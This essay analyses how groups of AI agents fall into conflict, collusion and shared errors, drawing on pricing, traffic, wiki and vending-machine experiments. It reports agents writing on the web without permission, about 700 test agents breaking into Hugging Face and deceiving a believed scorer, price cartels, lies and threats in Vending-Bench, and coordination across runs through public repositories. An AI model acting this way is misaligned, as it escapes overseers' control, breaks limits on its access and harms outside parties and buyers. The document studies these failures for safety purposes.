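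### Copies that cooperate because they reason alike

The same similarity could give copies a reason to cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in the 1980s that players who know they reason alike should expect to reach the same decision. By this reasoning, which he called superrationality, they should compare only the outcomes in which they choose alike, and so cooperate.

Suppose an agent in a single prisoner's dilemma believes that its twin will make the same choice with probability q, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is worth 3q, because the agent gets 3 if the twin also cooperates and nothing otherwise. Defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q. Cooperating is worth more when

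3q > 5 − 4q, or q > 5/7,

which is about 0.71. Two instances with identical contexts and no randomness always match, so for them the comparison is between 3 and 1.

Causal decision theorists object that an agent should consider only what its choice brings about. The twin is a separate instance, which may already have chosen, and nothing the agent does now will change the twin's choice. If the twin cooperates with some fixed probability p, defecting has an expected payoff of 4p + 1 and cooperating has one of 3p, so defecting is always better by 1 + p. On this view, an agent's cooperation is evidence that its twin cooperates too, but it doesn't cause the twin to cooperate, and it lowers the agent's own payoff.

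Defenders of superrationality reply that twins who follow the causal argument get 1 each, while superrational twins get 3 each. The causal theorist can accept this but still say that each superrational twin would have got 5 by defecting, given what the other did. On this view, it may be better to be the kind of agent that cooperates with its copies, but defecting is still the better act once the twin's choice is fixed. Payoffs alone can't settle the dispute, because it is about whether an agent should treat its choice as evidence of its twin's choice or only as a cause.

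An agent that accepts Hofstadter's argument has reason to cooperate with its twin only if the twin's choice varies with its own. A high rate of agreement is not enough to show this. Suppose instances of a model cooperate 90% of the time, independently of one another. Two of them match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of games, which is above the 5/7 threshold. But the twin cooperates 90% of the time whatever the agent does, so defecting is worth 5 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 4.6 and cooperating only 2.7.

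Superrational cooperation between the pricing agents of two rival shops would be collusion, even though it would involve no agreement, threat or memory of past prices. Isolating the agents would not stop it. An investigator could test for it by changing only what an agent believes about its rival. If the agent kept its price high when told that the rival was a copy of itself, but undercut a rival it believed to be a different model, it was probably relying on the similarity between them. Changing the payoffs would give a more exact test. If the reward for defecting alone rose from 5 to 9, the threshold for cooperating would rise to 9/11, or 0.82, so an agent that put the chance of a match at 0.75 should switch to defecting.

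Anthropic's copies defected together, so their game shows no sign of such reasoning. Copies that cooperate in another game might be superrational, or they might have a trained habit of cooperating with everyone. Pairing them with an agent they know is different would help separate these explanations.

### Sellers that match prices without a channel

In Anthropic's pricing game, the sellers that matched prices without a private channel could still see a public listings board. If their prices drifted apart after the board was removed, the sellers had been following one another. If the prices stayed identical, the sellers were probably reaching the same price separately, as Lee's Gemini sellers did when they all opened at exactly 3.00 before seeing a rival's price.

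Neither result would show that buyers paid too much. To show that, we need to compare the price with the competitive one and then change the payoffs. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, high prices disappeared when both agents were told to ignore future profit, which points to collusion rather than an inability to find the competitive price.

The replacement test is less informative here. In Lee's experiments, average profits exceeded the competitive level by nearly as much in markets with two different models as in markets with one. If prices stay high after a change of model, the two models might be colluding, or both might have learned to set high prices independently.

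### The flooded job queue

Anthropic also attributes its flooded job queue, which accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests in one run, to agents making similar decisions. But agents with very different habits would flood a free resource too if asking more often improved their chances.

A simple model shows how strong this incentive can be. Ten agents compete for capacity worth 100 points, and each gets a share equal to its share of all requests. If a request costs c points, an agent that sends r of the R requests earns

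100r/R − cr.

In equilibrium, each agent sends 9/c requests, where c is the number of points it loses per request. That is 9,000 requests if c is 0.001 and 9 if c is 1. Each agent gets a tenth of the capacity either way, so the extra requests gain the group nothing. But an agent that cut back alone would lose most of its share.

An operator could therefore run the payoff test by charging for requests. If the agents cut back roughly in line with the price, the flood was a conflict over capacity. If they kept asking 30 times a second even at a loss, they were probably following a shared habit, such as a standard way to program the wait for a free slot.

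We would learn little from isolating the agents, because they already had no way to coordinate. Giving them a shared forum would be more useful. If they then agreed on turns and kept to them, that would show they had preferred an orderly queue but had no way to arrange one. Replacing one agent with a more patient one would not reveal whether the others were calculating or acting from habit, because in either case the newcomer would lose its place and the flood would continue.

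### Fifty drivers and one warning

A driver on a crowded road, by contrast, can gain by switching roads even if no one else does. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents running on one GPT model chose between two identical roads in each of 60 rounds. A trip took 20 + 80s minutes, where s was the share of drivers on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. The agents could not talk to each other. Each saw its own last five trips and, in most versions, a message sent to all drivers.

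When the message named the road that had been less crowded in the previous round, trips averaged 64 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues then added one sentence warning that many drivers would probably switch to that road and might congest it. About 96% of the agents now used the other road, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. All ten groups were still stuck when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds.

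The payoffs cannot explain this, because each agent hurt itself by staying. With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, a trip on the crowded road took about 95 minutes, and a driver who switched alone would have needed 26. In the queue, by contrast, an agent that held back would have lost its place. The drivers seem to have made the same wrong forecast. Each expected the others to move to the emptier road, so hardly anyone moved. They often mentioned other drivers switching when they gave their reasons, though such explanations do not prove how a model reached its choice.

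Without the shared message, the agents still acted alike because they were all reacting to their own slow trips. Nearly all of them changed roads in every round, so the crowd moved back and forth and trips averaged 96 minutes. Giving agents different information worked better. In groups of 20 that received only the previous round's travel times, trips averaged 71 minutes. When five of the 20 received the tip and warning instead, the average fell to 65 minutes. Differences in context can therefore partly substitute for differences between models.

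Ezaki and colleagues also tested other models, using a single model for the whole group each time. The warning made groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash avoid the recommended road more often, but it added only about 3 and 5 minutes to their trips, respectively, and neither group got stuck. Letting the original model reason before choosing shortened trips under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. The shared tendency to avoid the recommended road therefore wasn't limited to one model, but its severe form depended on the model and its settings.

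Replacing a single agent would have been a weak test, because moving one more driver to the empty road in the 47-to-3 case lowers the average trip only from 91 to 88 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues have not yet mixed different models in one group, but they did replace some agents with people. With the warning, groups of 20 people averaged 62 minutes and groups of 20 agents averaged 96. Groups of 15 agents and five people averaged 71. The people in these mixed groups learned to use the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

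The human groups stayed balanced, and their members behaved less alike than the agents did. Some people consistently took the recommended road and others consistently avoided it, whereas almost all the agents avoided it. The comparison is not exact, because the people earned a bonus for short trips and took part at a different time. Every agent's prompt also included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the second-guessing.

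### The wiki that agents used to help one another

Two incidents in 2026 raise the same questions outside planned experiments. Between 24 May and 22 June, agents run by OpenAI used a few small German wikis to help one another with timed research tasks. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) describes tasks with five or six similar questions about public statistics. An agent that had reached the fourth question would write down the earlier questions and its answers so that an agent still at the second could prepare. OpenAI had not given the agents permission to write on the web. According to Nolan (2026), the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

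De Marzo and colleagues removed accounts that belonged to people, then counted 13,661 edits under 3,099 names the agents had chosen for themselves. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) puts the total at about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names, but cautions that the number of names is not the number of agents. It adds that investigators could not determine whether the tasks were part of training or evaluation.

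Sharing answers on the wiki was collusion, because the agents were supposed to work separately. The investigators quoted in Import AI (2026) say that the agents used the wiki "primarily to help them succeed at their task". But agents that posted answers often gained nothing by it. Most were active for only a few hours, and the agents that later read their answers could not help them in return. A shared reward, like that of a coding agent and its lenient checker, does not explain why they posted.

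Copying explains much of how the agents organised themselves. The wiki had no index, so newcomers found pages mainly through a list of recent edits. If a page took up a fifth of that list, a newcomer that joined an existing page chose it about a fifth of the time. The agents also copied from recent names when they built their own from pieces such as "Research", "Helper" and "Scout". If two in ten recent names contained "Scout", about two in ten new names did too. De Marzo and colleagues reproduced the popularity of different pieces with a simulation in which each newcomer copied 93% of its pieces from recent names and invented the rest.

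Their analysis of wording separates copying from the model's own habits. When two forms of an expression were in use, the probability that an agent wrote the first was

a + (1 − a − b)s,

where s is the first form's share of the uses already on the page. The agent writes the first form out of habit with probability a and the second with probability b, and otherwise copies the page. The habits a + b came to 0.09 on average for terms coined on the wiki and 0.28 for typographic choices such as capital letters. In this model, then, agents copied coined terms 91% of the time and typography 72% of the time. An agent that had seen only "confirmed" on a page still wrote "CONFIRMED" in 14% of cases.

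Some of this resemblance may have arisen without copying. Agents on the same page often had the same task, and the logs do not record what they read. The coined terms are the best evidence of copying, since an agent is unlikely to use an invented expression it has never seen. An isolation test would give new agents the same tasks and an empty wiki. If they still chose the same names and formats, the model or the task would explain the resemblance.

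Copying also doesn't explain the main decision. De Marzo and colleagues model where agents wrote, what they called themselves and how they phrased their notes, but not why they chose to help. *The Crowd in the Machine* compares the agents to people in a disaster, who gather on one platform and quickly develop shared conventions, as Twitter users did during the 2013 attack on the Westgate shopping centre in Nairobi. Those people self-organised without sharing a model, so self-organisation alone is not evidence that the agents' common model caused them to cooperate.

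Copying can also turn cooperation into shared errors. De Marzo and colleagues warn that whoever writes first can steer those who arrive later. If someone had posted a wrong answer early, many agents might have repeated it, including some that would have found the right one on their own.

### When agents follow the group

Laboratory studies suggest that this risk extends beyond names and formats. De Marzo and colleagues cite experiments in which agents followed majorities in groups of more than a thousand, and others in which conformity led groups into states that each member would have rejected alone. Anderson cites work by Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of agents often behaved less ethically than a single agent running the same model.

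Anthropic tested groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the right option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the errors came from how the groups shared and weighed evidence. Isolating the agents would not have helped, because none of them would have had all the facts.

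Agents in such a group may agree for reasons unrelated to a common reward or a false belief learned in training. Replacing one agent with an agent that runs on a different model would show whether the problem lies in how the original model discusses evidence. If the new agent pressed a fact that only it held and the others changed their votes, the group had needed a dissenter. If the others ignored the fact, replacing one agent would not be enough to fix the problem.

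### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

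A shared purpose explains much of what the agents did. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they looked for another way to pass. An analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about how the test was scored, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers or strengthen the group. An agent could have several motives.

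If the agents had cared only about their own scores, however, many would probably have used the others' discoveries without contributing any. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of this. Agents freely shared findings that did not help with their own tasks, and some risked failing a task to gain information for the others. Several of these agents believed they had already lost their chance to pass, so they were risking less than it seemed.

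This willingness to help suggests a shared disposition. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent was an important reason they deferred to others. Something close to an isolation test also happened by accident when OpenAI's move to a fresh system on 6 July erased an earlier message board. Agents in the next set of runs started a new board on 8 July, and a few hours later another agent founded the main one without knowing about it, so the agents had not simply copied the idea from their predecessors.

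Once the board existed, agents were also influenced by each other's example. On 11 July, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined the attack. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the task's scope but went on because "task impossible, peers doing it". The 90% figure probably overstates the influence of peers because, as Anderson points out, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the experiments never used the board.

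Peers could also encourage restraint. One agent asked the board whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to join. But Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human.

The agents' use of personal mailboxes shows the effects of disposition first and then of copying. One agent set up a mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and its peers began to leave messages in its mailbox. Later, an agent inspected a mailbox and noted that it would adopt "this new convention". Agents that share a model may be likely to invent the same thing more than once, and copying then spreads it faster than separate invention could.

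The collusion also depended on a shared error. The agents believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they ran large projects to deceive it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such scorer. The agents got this belief from a paper about the test, and it then spread through the board. Changing the payoffs might have ended the cooperation but would not have corrected the belief.

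The evidence about motives is less certain than the record of messages. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material and found that it made mistakes. The model had itself taken part, and they could not rule out that it was deliberately deceiving them. They did not have time to check the classification of the 100 agents in detail.

New experiments could separate the causes better. If agents with solvable tasks ignored an existing message board, the impossible tasks had motivated the coordination. If they still helped strangers to their own disadvantage, disposition would be the more likely explanation. Changing the model would give results that are harder to interpret, because a model from another developer might have the same disposition. Anderson reports that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission during tests by the UK AI Security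 Institute, though apparently less seriously, so the behaviour is not limited to OpenAI's models. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its agents to work together in a similar way to OpenAI.

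## Which causes the three failures share

The attack on Hugging Face combined collusion with a shared false belief, and the same payoffs can lead agents to either fight or collude. Overlaps like these suggest that conflict, collusion and shared errors have common causes. If so, a company might reduce all three with one remedy, but otherwise a remedy for one may do nothing about the others or make them worse.

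### The argument, premise by premise

Developers build and test each agent separately, and no agent's goal includes the result for the whole group. But once the agents are running, the best action for each depends on what the others do. Agents can therefore each behave well and still produce a bad result together.

Anderson concludes that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members. He cites Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who showed that agents that each accept correction can form a group that does not. His clearest example is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had Claude split the attacks into tasks that looked harmless and pass them to other instances of Claude. Anthropic's monitoring failed because the harm was spread over many agents.

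But people had planned the joint result of that campaign from the start. Parts that are good individually can combine into a bad whole for many reasons, so the conclusion could be true even if conflict, collusion and shared errors had nothing else in common. Whether they share causes depends on how well each premise fits each failure.

Developers still test agents mostly one at a time. According to Anderson, the system cards in which they publish their results contain only one test of how agents treat each other, Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending machines. The only other multi-agent tests he mentions are basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic also tested teams of agents on web research and programming for its earlier Opus 4.8 system card. But it lists these as capability tests too, and a team that programs well may still collude.

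Testing agents one at a time hides conflict and collusion more than it hides shared errors. A pricing agent can't fight or collude without a rival, so a tester has to put it in a market. But a tester can find shared errors by testing agents separately and comparing their answers case by case. For example, a bank can show the same 1,000 known frauds to each of its five detectors. If each detector misses 100, any two should have about 10 misses in common if their errors are independent, and 100 if their errors are identical.

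The premise about goals describes conflict well. Each agent at the reservoir pumps water for its own company, and nobody has told it to keep the reservoir full. The premise fits collusion less well, because the coding agent and its lenient checker earn a joint reward and pursue a joint result, though their goals leave out the company. The premise is irrelevant to shared errors. All five fraud detectors already share the goal of protecting the bank, and they would miss the same frauds even if we added a sentence about teamwork to their instructions.

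In all three failures, the damage depends on the combination of the agents' actions. In conflict and collusion, the best action for each agent also depends on what it expects the others to do. Shared errors don't require this second kind of dependence. If five agents check for the same fraud, each should flag it whatever the other four do, although the fraud succeeds if all five miss it. Incentives play no part in the simplest cases of shared error, so an explanation based on incentives can cover at most conflict and collusion.

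### What changes when a cause changes

We can also look for common causes by changing one condition at a time and asking what happens to each failure. The table covers four possible causes. Some entries are based on experiments and others only on reasoning.

| Candidate cause | Change | Conflict | Collusion | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goals that leave out the group** | Agents count each other's results | Weaker | Stronger | Little change |
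| | Agents count everyone affected | Weaker | Weaker | Little change |
| **Similar training** | Agents run on different models | Weaker or stronger | Sometimes weaker | Weaker, but still present |
| **Missing institutions** | A third party enforces promises | Weaker | Stronger, unless it rejects harmful deals | Little change |
| | Agents have reputations and can complain | Weaker | Weaker or stronger | Weaker only if some agents see the error |
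| **Shared environment** | Agents get a common channel | Often weaker | Stronger | Corrected or spread |
| | Agents get separate resources and information | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker if the source was at fault, but agents can't pool facts |

### Whose results an agent counts

Suppose each agent adds to its own payoff a fraction w of the other agent's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, if B cooperates, A values cooperating at 3 + 3w and defecting at 5. If B defects, A values cooperating at 5w and defecting at 1 + w. Once w exceeds 2/3, A does better by cooperating in both cases. Giving this much weight to the other's payoff saves the reservoir, but it also creates a cartel between the two rival shops, because each now values the other's profit.

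The result changes if each shop also gives the buyers the same weight w. In that example, every point the shops earn comes from the buyers, so whatever A earns, the other shop and the buyers together lose. A therefore values each outcome at (1 − w) times its own earnings, and for any w below 1 it ranks the outcomes as a selfish shop would. It undercuts its rival, and the buyers keep their low prices.

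Telling agents to consider the group can thus fix one failure and cause another, depending on who belongs to the group. An agent usually hears from its principal and other agents, but its context may never mention the people a cartel harms. Principals also leave out much of what they want. In Anthropic's example, a user who asks for new shoes assumes the agent will respect their size and budget. An agent that pursues the stated goal literally may sacrifice interests that nobody thought to mention.

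A principal may even change an agent's goal without meaning to. Fish and colleagues found that innocuous-looking phrases in the instructions substantially changed how far sellers raised prices, and their results extended to auctions. Clearer goals might therefore reduce both conflict and collusion, but they would not help the fraud detectors catch a fraud that their model misclassifies.

### How a shared model could raise prices

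Similar training is the obvious cause of shared errors. In theory, it can also lead agents to set high prices without threats, messages or memory of past prices.

Suppose two sellers ask a language model what to charge, and it recommends either the monopoly price of 1.92 or the competitive price of 1.47. In the market Keppo and colleagues used, each seller earns 33.7 if both charge the high price and 22.3 if both charge the low one. If they charge different prices, the seller with the lower price earns 36.8 and the other earns 11.8, according to the demand formula. The developer collects the profits its customers report and trains the model to recommend the more profitable price more often.

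If the sellers use unrelated models, the low price earns more whatever the rival charges, so training pushes prices down. Now let both use the same model. In a share c of markets, something in the common facts leads the model to give both sellers the same advice. In the rest, it advises each independently. Let h be the probability that it recommends the high price. On average, sellers advised to charge the high price then earn more than those advised to charge the low one if

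11.4c > (1 − c)(10.5 − 7.4h).

The left side is the gain from the markets where both sellers get the same advice, since 33.7 − 22.3 = 11.4. The right side is the loss from the other markets, where charging the high price costs a seller 10.5 if its rival charges the low price and 3.1 if the rival charges the high one.

If c is above about 0.48, the high price looks better however rarely the model recommends it, and training pushes prices up. If c is below about 0.21, training always pushes prices down. In between, the outcome depends on where the model starts, so a small bias from earlier training could decide what buyers pay. At c = 0.3, for example, a model that starts out recommending the high price in more than 76% of cases will recommend it more and more often, while one that starts below 76% will move towards the low price.

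This resembles superrational cooperation between copies, but no agent has to reason about its copy. Training produces the effect because it rewards the model's advice for profits that came partly from giving the rival the same advice. Using two models from different developers would lower c, though not necessarily to zero, since such models also tend to give the same answers.

Nothing enforces these high prices. A seller that ignored the advice and charged 1.65 would earn 41.0 instead of 33.7, so prices stay high only as long as the sellers follow the model's advice. Economists who define collusion as including punishment for sellers that deviate would not call this collusion. Experiments offer little support for a shared-model effect so far, because Lee's single-model markets were not reliably more profitable than his mixed ones. But his models did not learn from the profits of many sellers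 at once, so his experiment did not test this mechanism.

### Mixed models, truces and conventions

Mixing models can make a fight more or less likely. Suppose each of three agents in a dispute is inclined to make peace with probability 0.5. If they are copies that always have the same inclination, all three want peace in 50% of disputes. If their inclinations are independent, all three want it in only 12.5% (0.5³), but at least one does in 87.5%. Mixing therefore makes a fight less likely if one agent that wants peace can calm the others, and more likely if one agent that doesn't can block a settlement. In Anthropic's migration experiment, a truce needed the agreement of all three agents.

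Copies also find conventions more easily. When 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents chose the same branch name, the match didn't help them, but two agents picked at random from that group would have matched at least 35% of the time without communicating. That would help two agents that had lost contact and had to guess where the other had left a message. A mixed group would probably need to agree on a convention explicitly. The nearest evidence is the driving experiment, in which two cars failed to clear a path because researchers had trained their models on different conventions.

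An operator can sometimes break a shared habit without buying a second model. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), 16 agents on one model searched a 101-by-101 grid for high-scoring cells. Each had 15 guesses and could see three neighbours' guesses and scores. By default, the agents tended to start at the centre of the grid. On the hardest maps, only about 5% of cells scored 80 or more out of 100. Sixteen independent random guesses have a 56% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>16</sup>) of hitting at least one such cell, but 16 agents that choose the same cell learn no more than one agent would.

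He and colleagues then added one sentence telling the agents to choose their first cell at random. This raised the group's payoff by more than three times the difference between the best and worst of the eight communication networks they tried. Networks that spread information faster also helped the agents that started at random, but made no significant difference to the others.

The remedy worked because, as far as the agents knew, every starting cell was equally good. Random answers would not help fraud detectors, because differences between detectors are useful only if some are right when others are wrong. For monitoring, Anderson recommends using a different model from the one being watched, ideally from another family, although models from different families still make correlated errors.

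### When Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents

Training can also teach habits that encourage several failures. The best evidence comes from Vending-Bench, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers, negotiating by email and setting prices. Its score is the money it has at the end. In the Arena version, as Futurism describes it, several agents each run a machine at the same location. They can email one another.

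Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Anthropic found that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had unintentionally contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left that training out of Opus 4.8.

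Anderson attributes the lies, threats and cartels to this training and writes that they disappeared once Anthropic removed it. However, Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, even though it showed none of their deception or power-seeking. In one case, the model accepted a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

Opus 4.8 also frequently threatened a price war against sellers that broke an agreement. It warned one rival that it and another seller had far deeper reserves and would outlast the rival. A price war is a form of conflict that would have hurt all the sellers, but Opus 4.8 used the threat of one to hold a cartel together. An agent that has learned to threaten rivals effectively may therefore be better at both fighting and colluding.

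The before-and-after comparison is not a clean experiment, because Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 may differ in other ways. Anthropic names Opus 4.7 as an example of a model with this training, but Andon Labs saw the same behaviour in two other models. Opus 4.8 also often recognised that it was in a simulation, and sometimes used this to justify fixing prices.

Removing the training seems to have left the model easier to exploit. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 also negotiated prices about half as high as those Opus 4.8 accepted. Anthropic reports that in the single-player version, Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992 and Opus 4.7 with $10,937 at the highest reasoning setting. At a lower setting, the gap was much smaller, with $5,787 for Opus 4.8 and $7,971 for Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled Opus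 4.8's context and made it lose track of earlier events, so the missing training probably explains only part of the gap at the highest setting.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published 12 days later, reports a return to deception. Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 finished last despite its willingness to collude.

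In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally prone to collude, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. Email volume does not explain the whole difference, because the share of emails about coordination was also more than twice as high for Fable 5.

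### Promises that somebody enforces

People rely on courts and reputations to enforce agreements, and Anthropic points out that agents enter a market with neither. Giving agents both would reduce conflict, since they often fight because they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. But it could also strengthen cartels, whose members have the same trouble trusting each other.

Suppose agents A and B each leave a deposit of d points with a third party and lose it if they defect. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 5 − d instead of the 3 from cooperating, and defecting against a defector earns 1 − d instead of 0. Any deposit above 2 makes cooperation the better choice in both cases. Such a deposit would keep the reservoir full, but it would also keep two shops' prices high. Human courts avoid this problem by refusing to enforce price-fixing agreements. Similarly, whoever holds the agents'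 deposits would need to check each deal for harm to outsiders.

The lack of enforceable promises cannot be a common cause of the three failures in any simple sense, because it permits conflict and hinders collusion. Cartels tend to break down without enforcement. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to two rivals and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke truces with its competitors. Broken agreements like these harm agents that want to avoid conflict, but benefit customers who want low prices.

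Recourse, meaning somewhere to take a complaint, has a better chance of reducing both. The Arena gives each agent a tool for reporting unfair behaviour. Andon Labs quotes Opus 4.8 wondering whether a rival might report it for collusion, then going ahead because the rules did not seem to forbid price coordination. On another occasion, the model declined to collude because it thought collusion was risky and probably against the rules. The complaints procedure seems to have influenced the model, but only as far as it expected a penalty. Such a procedure also doesn't help buyers who never learn of the cartel, because they don't know to complain.

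Reputations are harder to build for agents than for people. As Anthropic notes, a user can copy or repurpose an agent at will, so an agent with a bad reputation could return under a new name. If the reputation attached to the base model instead, thousands of unconnected users would suffer for one user's agent. Attaching it to the principal would avoid both problems if agents had to prove whom they work for. A reliable reputation can also help a cartel, because other sellers rarely undercut a seller known to punish every price cut.

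### Whom to believe

Institutions also help people decide whose information to trust. Anthropic tested how well agents do this without institutions. A listener agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered. Nobody warned the listener, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted true reports.

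As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of two Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Anthropic compared the models with a rule that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. That rule works if the other scouts err independently. But if two scouts ran on the same model and made the same mistake, the rule would ignore a scout that was right, so a reputation based on agreement can lead a system to accept a shared error as true.

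Agents that are too trusting may believe a liar, but agents that are too sceptical may ignore a colleague who has the crucial fact. The four-agent votes described earlier tested for the second problem with what Anthropic calls a "hidden profile", in which the facts that everyone knows point to the wrong answer. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of candidate A, and each also knows one point in favour of candidate B that the others don't. If every point counts equally, each agent prefers A by three points to one, but together they know four points for B and only three for A, so B is the better choice.

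The groups could discuss the evidence before voting, but only those running on Mythos 5 usually chose correctly. In comparable experiments with people, members either never mention information that only they have or stop pressing it once the group seems to agree. The votes alone do not show which of these happened among the agents.

This experiment fits poorly with the premise that failures arise because no agent's goal includes the joint result. The agents were voting on a common decision, had no rival interests and could communicate. Changing their rewards would not have led them to combine the facts.

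Anthropic argues that making agents more or less trusting in general would only replace one failure with another, and that agents need social arrangements that reward useful dissent and penalise lying. In peer review, for example, critics can object to an author's claims. But Mythos 5 did far better than the other models without any new institution, so much of the difference must come from the models themselves. Anthropic also reports that every model it tested could recognise in the abstract that consensus is not necessarily evidence, but did not act on this unless prompted.

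Another of its experiments suggests that nominal roles and leaders do little to help agents work together. Groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some groups were only told to form teams, some had assigned roles, and others had one agent as chief executive. The games were bad in every case, and how the group was organised made little difference. The choice of model mattered more. Groups of 80 running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes respectively but completed few, while newer models completed most of theirs. Since all the agents wanted the same game, this failure was miscoordination. A chief executive with real power over the code might have had more effect.

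### Shared channels and shared workspaces

Many of the failures described so far depended on a space the agents shared. The migration agents fought over one machine, pricing agents matched each other on a public listings board, and a false belief about scoring spread through a message board. According to Anderson, Mythos 5 instances in tests by the UK AI Security Institute used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs, and they used accounts that other agents had created.

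A communication channel let the migration agents agree on truces, but it also let the pricing agents fix minimum prices. In a hidden-profile task, where each agent holds some facts the others lack, the agents can combine those facts only by communicating, but a group that discusses only what everyone already knows will confirm a mistake. Monitoring the channel can help an operator tell these uses apart, unless agents hide their signals or collude without messages.

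Giving each agent its own workspace prevents some conflicts over files, but it also gives up the benefits of having several agents improve the same file. In the game experiment, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes largely by not working on each other's files, so the typical agent wrote most of the code in the files it used. Anthropic regards this as a poor solution because the agents hardly worked together. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high rate of completed changes with substantial sharing of code.

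Anthropic's search for security flaws shows what agents may gain from both arrangements. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and 15 open-source programs to examine, and asked them to review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. For comparison, independent agents each examined an assigned part of the code. With Mythos Preview, the group with the forum found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21.

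These totals exaggerate the forum's advantage. The group processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of its findings lay outside the parts of the code assigned to the independent agents. Within those parts, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per amount of text processed. They had only 12 findings in common, and the independent agents found 9 flaws that the larger group missed. An operator could keep some agents isolated at first and let them share findings later, although this would cost more than using only one arrangement.

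Separate workspaces limit errors that come from a common source, such as a misleading document or a hidden trigger in a code repository, but they do not remove errors that come from the model. Anderson also worries about harmful ideas spreading from agent to agent, but he cites work by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found this risk easy to reduce at present. He suggests that this result may partly reflect the difficulty of simulating realistic spread.

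### One problem or three?

The opposing view is that conflict, collusion and shared errors are separate problems that happen to involve several agents. Conflict between agents with rival principals calls for enforceable agreements, collusion calls for a competition authority, and errors shared by copies of the same model call for an independent check. On this view, any causes the three have in common are so broad that they apply to almost any group.

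Anthropic's migration experiment supports this objection. Almost all runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In both cases, the instructions left out the group and the agents' actions depended on one another, so the premises of the common-cause argument cannot explain why Mythos 5 agents usually made peace and Sonnet 4.6 agents usually did not. The premises describe conditions that make a failure possible without making it likely.

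Anderson's account of training gives another reason to treat the failures separately. Training agents to cooperate can make them defer to a group and so encourage collusion. Rewarding each agent for its own contribution can lead agents to claim credit they don't deserve and hide their work from each other. Training them to compete may teach them to exploit others. He wants agents that stick to their assigned task when a group tries to recruit them, but not so stubbornly that they fight or resist correction. No single balance between cooperation and competition in training produces such agents.

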